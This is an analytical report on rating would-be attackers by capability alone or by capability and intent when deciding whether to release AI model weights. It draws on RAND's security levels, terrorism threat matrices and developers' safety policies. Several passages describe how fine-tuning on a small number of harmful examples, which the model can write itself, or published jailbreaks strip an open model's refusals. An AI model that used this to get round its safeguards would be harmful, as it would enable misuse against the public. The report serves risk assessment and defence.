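# Rating Attackers by Capability and Intent, or by Capability Alone, in AI Release Decisions

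## What do capability tiers and capability–intent matrices measure?

Capability tiers and capability–intent matrices are two methods for rating people who might do deliberate harm. A capability tier is a level in a ranking of attackers by resources and skill. A capability–intent matrix is a grid with capability on one axis and intent on the other. AI developers mostly use tiers, counterterrorism analysts often use matrices, and the two methods can rate the same attacker differently. For example, two groups of a dozen people might each have a million dollars, a few good programmers and six months to spare. One group wants to lock a hospital chain's computers and demand a ransom, while the other wants to kill as many people as possible. An analyst using tiers would put both groups on the same level. An analyst using a matrix would rate them equal on capability but far apart on intent.

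Real rankings lump people together in the same way. In 2024, the US research organisation RAND sorted would-be thieves of AI models into five levels of capacity, and the third level included hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. This grouping is sensible for designing security, because the same defences stop all of them, but it is less obviously sensible for a developer deciding whether to publish a model that nobody can later take back.

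### Capability, threat and risk

Capability is what an actor can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) splits it into six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The profile deliberately leaves out who the actor is, so an evaluator could give the ransom gang and the would-be mass killers identical profiles.

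Intent is what an actor wants and is willing to do, including the restraints it accepts. Threat is an actor's potential to cause harm, judged from capability and intent together. Under the US Department of Homeland Security's official glossary (DHS, 2010), an adversary may have the intent to do harm without the capability, while a threat has both. Capability also depends on the kind of attack, so a gang that is very good at breaking into networks may have little skill in a laboratory.

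Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how large it would be. For a deliberate attack, DHS calculates the likelihood by multiplying the chance that somebody attempts the attack by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Its glossary gives the example of a site where guards fail to stop an attack one time in ten and security equipment fails three times in ten. An attacker has to get past both, so an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. That figure describes the site's defences and doesn't include the chance that anyone will try. If one person tries in a decade, the owner can probably accept a 3% chance of a successful attack. If twenty people try, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds against the same defences is about 46%.

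DHS notes in passing that when people choose what to attack, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. The ransom gang might drop a plan on learning that it would kill thousands, while the other group might choose the plan for that reason. So an analyst cannot always estimate the likelihood first and then multiply it by the size of the harm.

In the study of AI, uplift is the increase in what an actor can do because it has a given model. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people access to a model, withholding it from another, and comparing their work. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions, some with several leading AI models and some with ordinary internet search. The novices with the models were about four times as accurate.

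Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. It is easy to confuse with uplift. The March trial measured uplift over a search engine, which its comparison group had. A developer about to publish a model when several like it already exist needs to compare it with those models instead. OpenAI faced this situation in August 2025 with its open model gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that on a test of troubleshooting in the biology laboratory, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI's testers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but most of what the model could do was already available.

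Uplift also measures capability alone. A trial can show that novices with a model get further than novices without one, but not how many such novices would want to make a pathogen. Estimating marginal risk also requires at least an assumption about that number.

### What "intent" covers

The word "intent" covers an actor's goal, its willingness to kill for that goal, and the restraints it accepts while pursuing it. These can vary separately. *The Dynamic Terrorist Threat* (Cragin and Daly, 2004) begins with the 1972 Munich Olympics, where eight Palestinians took nine Israeli athletes hostage. They wanted the release of 236 prisoners and the world's attention, and were willing to put lives at stake for it. All nine hostages died in the firefights after a failed police rescue, but a high death toll was not the attackers' goal. Terrorists of that period are usually thought to have cared more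 about reaching a large audience than killing many people, and this roughly limited the number of deaths. Al Qaeda, by contrast, made killing as many Americans as possible a primary objective.

An analyst who recorded only "hostile and willing to kill" would rate the Munich group and al Qaeda the same, even though they differed in how much restraint they showed. Goals alone are also a poor guide, since far more people want prisoners freed than would ever kidnap anyone.

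Official definitions of intent tend not to separate an actor's goal from what it is willing or unwilling to do. DHS defines intent as a desire to achieve an objective, and adds that an adversary's intent is its desire to carry out a type of attack or to attack a type of target. This covers the goal and most of the willingness, but leaves out what the actor would refuse to do. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, what the actor would refuse to do is arguably the part of intent that matters most, because such a weapon is useless to anyone who needs the damage to stay small.

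### Open weights and hosted access

A model's weights are its parameters, the numbers set during training that make it work. Open weights are published for anyone to download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source", since developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and process private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is the most detailed guidance so far on managing such releases. It begins with the substantial benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and network defenders can adapt it to their own systems.

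Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals by training the model further on a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model can write them when prompted. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Releasing the weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern because the models spread irreversibly and their safeguards are easily removed.

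The alternative is hosted access, where the model stays on the company's servers and users send it requests. The company can watch for patterns of abuse, limit how much any one customer uses, close accounts, tighten its filters, or switch the model off.

The contrast between closed and open models is less clear in practice. Tse and colleagues concede that people have misused closed models through their ordinary interfaces, and that customers have stripped safeguards from hosted models by using the companies' own services for further training. Most people can't tamper directly with the largest open models, because running and modifying them takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. But this protection is limited, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download. A release can also fall between open and closed. Z.AI first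 gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access through its servers, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Hosted access also produces evidence about intent. A company that runs its own model doesn't have to decide in advance which customers are dangerous. It can let them in, see what they ask for, and shut out those who start asking for help with a nerve agent. It will miss some of them, and careful attackers will hide their aims, but it can correct a mistake about a person after granting access. A developer cannot do this once it has published the weights, which is one reason waiting to publish has value.

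### The two questions

Tiers measure how strong a defence must be to stop a given attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about the theft of research ideas from AI companies. They ask what security an organisation would need if it wanted to protect a given idea from an adversary with a given level of capability. They leave the organisation to judge which adversaries are worth the expense.

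Such a method does include some intent, as an assumption. In RAND's 2024 work on stolen weights, experts scored how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each method of attack. They assumed that the attacker wanted the weights, and they factored in its willingness to bear the costs and risks of getting them. They did not consider what the attacker meant to do with the weights afterwards. This is a fair simplification for a defender, who has to keep out everyone trying to steal the weights, whatever their plans for them.

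Analysts use a capability–intent matrix to decide which attackers deserve attention. The political scientist J. David Singer had combined the two ratings in a formula by 1958. Cragin and Daly built their matrix for the US Air Force after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the government had declared a war on terrorism but could not pursue every armed group with equal force. They plotted 22 groups and rated Al Qaeda, the Lebanese group Hizballah and the Colombian guerrilla army FARC high on both capability and intent. The Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, were among the more capable groups, but Cragin and Daly judged them a minor threat to the United States because they had shown little hostility towards it. Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia was weaker but had shown that it would attack Americans abroad. A ranking by capability alone would have put the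 Tigers above Jemaah Islamiyah.

The intent axis on that chart measures hostility to the United States. An analyst in Sri Lanka could have used the same grid and put the Tamil Tigers in its most dangerous corner. That focus suits a tool made for the US government, but it limits how much of the chart an AI developer can use, because published model weights are available in every country at once.

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer has to ask whether its safeguards would survive tampering by a skilled programmer or a well-funded laboratory, and what each could get out of the model once the safeguards were gone. For this purpose, Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four types, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own, and define all four by skill and resources.

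They also observe that a single release exposes the model to every type of attacker at once. The comparison to a vault therefore doesn't fit, because a company guarding its weights can build defences that hold up to a chosen level of attacker, while a company publishing its weights keeps nobody out. If the model enables ten thousand people to carry out some serious attack, the harm depends on how many of them want to and how far they would go. The matrix covers these questions of intent, which the developer has to answer before release about people it will never observe.

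A developer that rates attackers by capability alone can try to avoid estimating intent by assuming that someone at every level of capability wants to do the worst. That may well be prudent for a model that could help kill very large numbers of people. But it is still an estimate of intent, set to the maximum at every level, and the developer should be able to explain why it chose that estimate.

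## How does a capability–intent matrix work?

A capability–intent matrix needs a scale for each axis and a way to combine them. The usual method goes back to Singer's 1958 formula, in which perceived threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, calls the formula "quasi-mathematical". The formula describes how dangerous a rival looks to a government, which may get either estimate wrong.

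Intelligence agencies worked this way before Singer described it. Vandepeer finds that British officials assessed Germany by its capabilities and intentions in 1928. Edwin Schwien's 1936 book *Combat Intelligence* discussed the same problem, using the German Second Army at the start of the First World War as an example. By 1947 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was writing surveys with titles such as *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*. In April 1950 the US policy paper NSC-68 compared Soviet intentions and capabilities with American ones, and that November the CIA estimated Soviet intentions and capabilities to judge when the Soviet Union might be ready for a general war.

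These analysts didn't need to multiply numbers. Vandepeer argues only that agencies treated capability and intent as the two things to find out, and he later criticises applying the model to terrorists.

Capability is usually easier to establish than intent. In the early Cold War, American and British analysts agreed about the Soviet Union's capabilities but disagreed about its intentions. Matthew Perl, a historian whom Vandepeer cites, found that the Americans inferred Soviet intentions from communist ideology, while the British weighed several kinds of evidence, including Soviet actions. Stephen Burt, a Canadian defence intelligence official, said in parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca that capabilities are much easier to deal with than intent because they are more concrete. His example was North Korea, which had talked colourfully about wanting certain weapons but had not said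 what it would do with them.

### The zero rule

In a 1998 article that Vandepeer quotes, the political scientist Richard Betts explained the effect of multiplying capability by intent: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." A heavily armed ally poses no threat, and neither does a hostile person with no weapon and no way of getting one. If the two factors were added instead, on scales from 0 to 5, an ally with the strongest possible army and no hostility would score 5 out of 10 and look like a moderate threat.

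Under this rule, wrongly scoring an actor 0 is a much more serious mistake than scoring 3 where 4 was right. If an analyst gives an actor 0 for intent, no amount of capability matters. The same holds for a 0 on capability. A person who badly wants to kill thousands but doesn't know how stays at 0 only until someone or something supplies the missing knowledge.

Cragin and Daly built the best-known matrix partly because analysts can misjudge a group's intent or its capability. In a short summary of their work, *Assessing the Dynamic Terrorist Threat* (2004), they write that US agencies had tracked al Qaeda long before September 11, 2001, but that many analysts still seem to have underestimated either the group's hostility or its ability to carry out a catastrophic attack.

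### Cragin and Daly's two scales

According to Cragin and Daly, American analysts had until then taken an "intuitive" approach. Some ranked terrorist groups by how many attacks each had carried out on US and other Western targets in a given period. Others studied a single group's methods, numbers and support without systematically comparing it with other groups. A count of recent attacks is a poor measure of the threat from a group that has gone quiet while deepening its members' hatred of the United States, and Cragin and Daly thought such groups might be more dangerous over the longer term.

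They set five thresholds on each axis, using RAND's records of about 3,800 international terrorist attacks between 1991 and 2000 and their own judgement of newer trends. A group that reached none of the thresholds on an axis scored 0.

| Score | Intent towards the United States | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-US rhetoric, or a stated goal of destabilising important US partners | Kill or injure 50 or more people in a single attack |
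| 2 | Association with another terrorist group that seeks to target US citizens and institutions | Intentionally target unguarded foreign nationals |
| 3 | An explicitly anti-Western ideology, or a history of significant attacks on an important US partner | Kill or injure 150 or more people in a single attack |
| 4 | Attacks on US citizens or property in pursuit of a local agenda | Strike at guarded targets |
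| 5 | Attacks that focus specifically on US targets | Successfully coordinate multiple attacks |

The intent scale rises from hostile statements to attacks. Nepal's Maoist rebels scored 1 because they denounced American imperialism but attacked only Nepalese targets. The Algerian group GSPC scored 2 for its ties to al Qaeda, although it had not attacked Americans either. FARC scored 4 for repeatedly attacking US-owned oil pipelines, which it did to weaken the Colombian government. Al Qaeda scored 5. An analyst can check most of this from public statements and a list of attacks, without claiming to know what anyone privately wants. The drawback is that a group can be scored on its associates rather than its own wishes, as happens at level 2.

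Many active groups would not reach even the lowest threshold on the capability scale, since the average terrorist attack between 1998 and 2002 killed about one person and injured three. Cragin and Daly ranked deliberate attacks on foreigners above killing or injuring 50 people because they judged that targeting foreigners takes more reconnaissance, technical skill and planning. For example, the attackers who killed 13 people in Karachi in May 2002 had apparently learned when a group of French engineers travelled between their hotel and their work.

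Guarded targets are harder still to attack. Cragin and Daly's example is the Tamil Tigers' raid on a Sri Lankan air base and airport in July 2001, which destroyed eight military and six civilian aircraft. At the top of the scale, they counted only attacks that took sophisticated planning, such as those of September 11. They excluded two attacks in Kenya in November 2002 because ramming a hotel and firing a portable missile at an Israeli airliner took little expertise or coordination.

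### What the scores do to the ranking

Cragin and Daly only plotted their codes on the grid, but multiplying the codes shows what Singer's formula would give for their data.

| Group | Intent | Capability | Intent × capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Qaeda | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| FARC | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Hizballah | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Lashkar-e-Toiba | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Tamil Tigers | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The Tamil Tigers tie with al Qaeda for first place among the 22 groups when ranked by capability alone. Multiplying capability by intent drops them to a tie for last with three other groups that scored 0 for hostility to the United States: the Basque separatists of ETA, the Real IRA in Northern Ireland, and the Israeli extremist group Kach. If an analyst added the two scores instead, the Tigers would score 5 and tie for sixth. Even under multiplication, a single point for anti-American rhetoric would raise their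 score to 5 and their rank to tenth.

The grid is read by quarter, with each scale divided in half. Only al Qaeda, FARC and Hizballah fall in the most dangerous quarter, which Cragin and Daly made the highest priority. They found it harder to rank the two mixed quarters, where groups are high on one scale and low on the other. The Tigers would become a serious adversary if they turned on the United States, and so would the hostile but weak Palestinian Islamic Jihad (4 for intent, 1 for capability) if it acquired the Tigers' skills. Multiplying the two scores into a single number hides which of these changes an analyst should watch for. FARC and Hizballah both come to 12, for instance, though FARC scored higher on intent and Hizballah on capability.

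Cragin and Daly also warned against inferring too much from a group's position in the corners of the matrix. A group in the most dangerous quarter might lack the ability or motivation to mount sophisticated attacks inside the United States. A weak group such as Abu Sayyaf in the Philippines (rated 2 for intent and 1 for capability) could still draw in the US government because it threatened a country whose help the United States wanted.

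### How far to trust the codes

Cragin and Daly's intent score for Lashkar-e-Toiba does not match their text. They use the Pakistani group to illustrate level 3 on the intent scale, saying that it endangers important US partners but does not attack US targets. In their table they give it a 4, the score for groups that do attack Americans or their property. With a 3, its product would drop from 8 to 6, and it would fall from a tie for fourth place to a tie for fifth with four other groups. It would stay in the same quarter of the grid, so the mismatch hardly affects their advice.

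Other judgements matter more, because FARC and Hizballah are each only one point inside the most dangerous quarter of the matrix, FARC on capability and Hizballah on intent. Cragin and Daly describe FARC in passing as about as capable as the Tamil Tigers, yet they score FARC 3 and the Tigers 5.

The choice of dates may have made the largest difference. They based the codes on what groups had said and done since 1998, but one of their examples of the highest level of intent is the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, which the US government blames on Hizballah. If they had looked back that far, they might well have given Hizballah a 5 for intent, and its product would have been 20. Neither period is obviously right, because old attacks may be poor evidence of a group's present aims, but a group that hasn't attacked in 20 years may only be waiting.

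Intent is also hard to keep out of the capability score. Cragin and Daly acknowledge that when a group has never killed 150 people in an attack, an analyst can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the desire. Their example is Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which had never killed that many in an attack of its own, even at the height of its campaign in Egypt. But its members played a significant part in the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed 224 people. Cragin and Daly therefore scored a group's perceived skill as well as its demonstrated skill. Without that adjustment, an analyst who works from past attacks would underrate the capability of any group that holds back, and might then count its restraint twice by also giving it a low score for intent.

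They allowed intermediate scores, such as 2.5, for a group between two steps or about to change significantly. They did not expect every reader to accept their thresholds, but argued that the method's value lay in having clear ones. This defence is reasonable, because a reader can use the published definitions to catch the mismatch over Lashkar-e-Toiba, but could not check an analyst's general impression that the group was "a serious concern".

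The matrix has a more important gap for anyone assessing published model weights. Cragin and Daly left out terrorists who belong to no organised group, citing the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh as an example. People who download a model may never have joined a group or issued a statement, and an analyst has no list of past attacks to score them by.

### National threat levels

Governments also use capability and intent to set public warnings about terrorism. *Australia's terror alert system updated to five levels*, from SBS, gives the definitions that Australia introduced in 2015. An attack was "possible" if intelligence showed limited intent or capability, "probable" if terrorists had both an intention and a capability to attack, and "expected" if there was credible, specific intelligence of a current intention, a capability and a plan. The "or" in the definition of "possible" works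 a little like Betts's rule, since a shortage of either factor keeps the level down. The first official advice under the new scale warned that individuals or groups in Australia had developed "both the intent and capability" for an attack, according to SBS's *Security agencies outline terror threat*.

Officials later dropped this wording from the public definitions. By August 2025 the Australian Government's *National Terrorism Threat Advisory System* page described "probable" as a concern about a "plausible" threat and "expected" as a concern about a "specific" one. Strategic Analysis Australia, in *Terrorism threat system must be improved*, complained that the government published the levels without explaining what each meant. The short definitions don't help much, because the one for "probable" mostly repeats the term and adds only that the government has a plausible threat in mind.

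In October 2025, Victoria Police's *National Terrorism Threat Advisory System* page gave the national level as "probable", meaning a greater than 50% chance of an attack in Australia, or of planning for one, within 12 months. Anyone can later compare this forecast with events, although the chance of an actual attack could be well below 50%, because planning counts too. Analysts still need to assess capability and intent to arrive at such a number. In September 2025, the Australian Government's *Current national terrorism threat level* statement argued that Islamic State had shown the capability for large operations abroad and intended to target the West.

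Cragin and Daly's matrix compares groups, while a national threat level combines everyone who might attack a country into one rating. A combined rating is closer to what an AI developer needs before a release, although a government, unlike the developer, can revise its decision when new intelligence arrives.

### A recent matrix that does multiply

In the summer of 2025, twelve graduate students at Pennsylvania State University applied Singer's formula at the request of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, though their report, *An Era of Hybrid Collusion* (Miller, Sheagley and colleagues, 2026), is not an official Army product. The students rated 16 armed groups and criminal gangs, along with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, on their will and capability to attack the US homeland. Both scales run from 0 to 10, so the product runs from 0 to 100. Several analysts scored each actor,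 and the students averaged the results.

The scale for will covers hostility and, to some extent, restraint. A group at 10 makes harming the United States a core goal and accepts virtually no limits on how it does so. A group at 9 is almost as hostile but may hold back slightly more. A group at 5 might attack if the United States got in its way, and any harm a group at 3 did to Americans would probably be incidental. A single scale is convenient, but it has no good place for a group that hates the United States intensely and still refuses to kill civilians.

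The students gave al-Qaeda's core organisation 10.0 for will and 6.7 for capability, for an overall score of 67.0. They gave Mexico's Sinaloa cartel 2.7 for will and 7.7 for capability, for an overall score of 20.8. They rated the cartel as more capable than al-Qaeda, but its overall score was less than a third of al-Qaeda's. Islamic State's central organisation ranked first among the groups and gangs with 67.9, but slightly different ratings would put al-Qaeda ahead.

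Miller and colleagues regard the Latin American cartels' low scores as a "structural anomaly". They say the cartels do more total damage to the United States than any other group but treat the country as a market, not a political enemy. The anomaly comes mainly from what the students chose to measure. A cartel can sell fentanyl in the United States without wanting to attack it. If the scale had measured willingness to profit from a product that kills its buyers, the Sinaloa cartel would have scored much higher, and the multiplication would have given a very different ranking.

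An analyst who doubts that anyone can read intent may prefer to rate behaviour instead. The Heritage Foundation's *2024 Index of US Military Strength* (2024) rates foreign powers on two five-step scales, one for behaviour (benign, assertive, testing, aggressive, hostile) and one for capability (from marginal to formidable). Its discussion of Russia shows why an analyst might rely on behaviour, which is harder to fake than a speech. Russia's behaviour and the placement of its forces contradicted what its officials were saying. This approach works fairly well for states, because their armies are visible from space, but less well for a person whose first hostile act is the attack itself.

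### Adding a third factor

Many analysts add other factors to capability and intent, most often the opportunity to attack or the target's vulnerability. Vandepeer notes that these supplement capability and intent rather than replace them. He compares the model to the detective's "means, motive and opportunity", except that police mostly use theirs to find a suspect after a crime, while intelligence analysts use theirs to anticipate threats.

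*Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023), a RAND report on foreign jihadist groups, uses access to chosen targets as the third factor. Access helps explain why some weak attackers succeed. A large group based abroad may have the intent and capability to do great harm but struggle to get anyone into the United States. A scattered network of radicalised individuals usually has less skill and less commitment to mass killing, but its members may already live near their targets. Kelly and colleagues point out that some attacks require only a vehicle and knowledge of where a crowd will gather.

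For an AI release, access to the model is separate from access to the target. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model. The model may teach a hostile person how to damage a water plant's controls, but that person still has to reach them. If the controls are connected to the internet, the model might help with that too, but if they aren't, somebody has to get into the building.

SP 800-30 (revised in 2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing risks to computer systems, has separate ratings for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Capability covers the adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what it hopes to do to an organisation and how much it minds being detected. Targeting covers how deliberately it has singled that organisation out. Each rating runs from very low to very high, and an assessor considers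 all three when judging how likely the adversary is to begin an attack. Rating targeting separately is useful because an organisation can be in danger from attackers who have never heard of it. A gang that scans the whole internet for badly protected servers might rate moderate on capability and very low on targeting, while a spy agency that has studied one defence contractor for a year would rate high on both.

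In *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, the law professor Jack Williams (2009) defines threat as the product of an adversary's capability, its intent, and a third factor, its authority to attack a specific target in a particular way. He argues that an adversary's culture and constituencies strongly influence the threat it poses, and works through the example of al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction. A group might own a chemical weapon and hate its enemy but depend on supporters or clerics who would not accept the weapon's use. An analyst who rated only capability and intent would have to treat that restraint as part of intent. Because Williams multiplies the factors, a group with no authority to use the weapon would score zero for a chemical attack, but could still score highly for a bombing that its supporters would accept.

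## How do capability-only tiers work, and why do AI developers use them?

Capability-only tiers rate attackers by what they can do and leave out intent. The main example in AI security is the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attempts to steal a model into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level has a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

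| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
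| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels also differ in what attackers start with. An OC1 attacker starts with nothing, an OC3 group already has extensive hacking infrastructure, and an OC4 operation can rely on a state for legal cover and intercepted communications. Attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can.

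RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a mix of funding, expertise, staff and access. Insiders fit the scale least well. A disgruntled senior researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the files. Both belong to OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

The levels rate operations rather than attackers, so a capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Whether a state runs an OC4 or an OC5 operation therefore depends partly on how badly it wants something.

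### From levels to defences

RAND used the levels to work out what protection a company would need. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, such as bribing an employee or exploiting out-of-date software, and asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for attackers at each level. If a method scored above 1 for OC3, the security standard for stopping OC3 had to include a defence against it. Eight methods were probably not feasible for attackers below OC4, so a company that worries about criminals but not about states can do without defences against them.

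Intent hardly matters for this task, because the same security measures keep out both terrorists and industrial spies. The number of attempts matters more, but the scores don't account for it because each one describes a single operation.

The scale also excludes models that a developer has already published, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. RAND's researchers left the decision to publish to others, saying only that it should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

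In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were able to reuse the five levels unchanged for the theft of research ideas, because the levels don't depend on what the attacker is stealing. They did have to lengthen the list of attacks to 44, partly because a valuable idea, unlike the terabytes of a large model's weights, can leak in a casual conversation at a party.

### Attackers in developers' safety policies

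AI developers also use tiers to decide when a model has become dangerous. In their safety policies, they typically commit to taking certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. For weapons and hacking, that capability is usually the ability to help someone. The same help makes far more difference to a novice than to an expert, so the policy has to specify whom the model would be helping.

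Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eight of the twelve describe attackers by skill or resources. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and Microsoft's to people with a PhD in a related field. The coding company Magic gives the most precise description, a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing power. Meta's policy uses vaguer terms, "high-skilled actors" and "a group with extensive resources". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker.

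OpenAI's policy describes some attackers by skill but also uses the bare labels "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Unlike a capability tier, the word "terrorists" roughly indicates motive but leaves skill open, since it covers both a teenager with a knife and an organisation with its own chemists.

According to Zhang, Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people likely to gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights at the level of RAND's OC3. This is reassuring only while the weights stay private, because publishing them would give these people the model without their having to steal it.

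### Traces of intent

Some policies hint at attackers' intent. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers in its policy to "even a determined actor", and Meta says it tries to model adversaries who are "incentivized" as well as competent. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It ties the recommended level of security to the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime", meaning one that enforces Anthropic's safety recommendations across the industry. For AI that can automate research, it adds that organisations under such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

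Two equally capable organisations would therefore be rated differently if they were under different restraints. This is at least partly a judgement about intent, but it is unusually easy to check because it depends on whether somebody enforces the rules rather than on what anyone privately wants.

At least two developers have published new documents since Zhang's survey, but both still define attackers mainly by capability. The April version of Anthropic's policy used a "moderately resourced" team backed by experts as its example of an attacker seeking a novel chemical or biological weapon. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, refers to a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic adds in the footnote that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for real-world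 attackers, which seems to require some view of who might try. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Its earlier policy remains the foundation. The framework has three tiers for biological and chemical risk. A model is in the middle tier if it could give novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and in the top tier if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For hacking, the middle tier covers models that could give substantial help to "small organizations".

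### Who can modify an open model

Developers that publish weights have the least control over who uses their models, yet Zhang found that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no descriptions of attackers. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 partly fills this gap. It divides the people who might misuse an open model into four types:

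- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on existing software and on published jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals.
- Skilled developers can modify the model on a single machine with publicly available tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build autonomous agents with it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

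These types measure how much a person can change a model, not how much harm the person could do with it. A professional team of programmers may know nothing about viruses, and an experienced virologist may be an ordinary user.

Tse and colleagues think the interaction between the types matters more than any one type, because ordinary users can download a model after a more capable team has removed its safeguards. They conclude that a developer should assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, and should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

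This interaction is also a problem for the capability–intent matrix. The team that removes the safeguards may not want to hurt anyone and may just find the refusals annoying. The person who downloads the modified model may have a strong wish to kill but no technical skill. If each were rated separately using Singer's formula, the team would score near zero for lack of hostility and the user near zero for lack of capability, even though together they could be very dangerous. A developer can avoid this error by assuming that the safeguards will be removed.

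### Zhang's six attributes

RAND's levels and the four types of user each put attackers on a single scale. Zhang instead rates them on six separate attributes, with 29 tiers in total.

| Attribute | Codes | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | S1–S5 | Types prompts into existing products | Does what experts had thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful subject | P1–P5 | None | Intuitive mastery |
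| Organisation | C1–C5 | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | I1–I4 | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | F1–F5 | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | T1–T5 | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The tiers allow 12,500 profiles, so an evaluator can describe attackers who would be hard to place on a single scale, such as a small extremist cell with little money but good knowledge of chemistry.

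Zhang used a method for building taxonomies that starts by choosing one criterion for all the attributes. Under this criterion, each attribute must be a capacity that would help an attacker use AI systems to do harm. This excludes intent from the start, because a motive isn't a capacity. The exclusion is a decision about scope, not a finding that motives are unimportant.

Some tier boundaries come from records of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 each. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin. The attribute is supposed to measure how much money attackers have, but these figures show only what they spent, so they would understate the resources of a rich group that chose a cheap method.

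### Two profiles without motives

Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher, coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The codes mean that the researcher can run an AI model independently, has some specific expertise, works alone, has access to restricted equipment (here a shared university laboratory), has less than $1,000, and pursues the plan for one to six months.

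The second is a criminal group of five, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. Its members can build software around AI models but know only the basic concepts of their subject. They have an informal leader, their own infrastructure and $50,000 to $1 million, and they spend a day to a week on an operation.

The written descriptions don't quite match these codes. The researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer products, which sounds closer to S1 than S2. That difference could matter for open weights, because S2 is the lowest tier at which a person can run a downloaded model without help. The gang rents its infrastructure, but I3 is for attackers who control their own.

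In the descriptions the researcher is "ideologically committed" and the gang is "motivated by financial gain", but no code records either motive.

Leaving out motive matters little when the purpose is to design a test. The researcher already knows some microbiology, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps people with real expertise plan and carry out a long project. The gang lacks knowledge of its targets, so tests for the gang should measure whether the model supplies that knowledge over several sessions. Both recommendations would stay the same if the researcher and the gang swapped motives. The codes are less useful for judging what would happen after the test, such as how much harm the gang would be willing to do.

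### Does time horizon measure determination?

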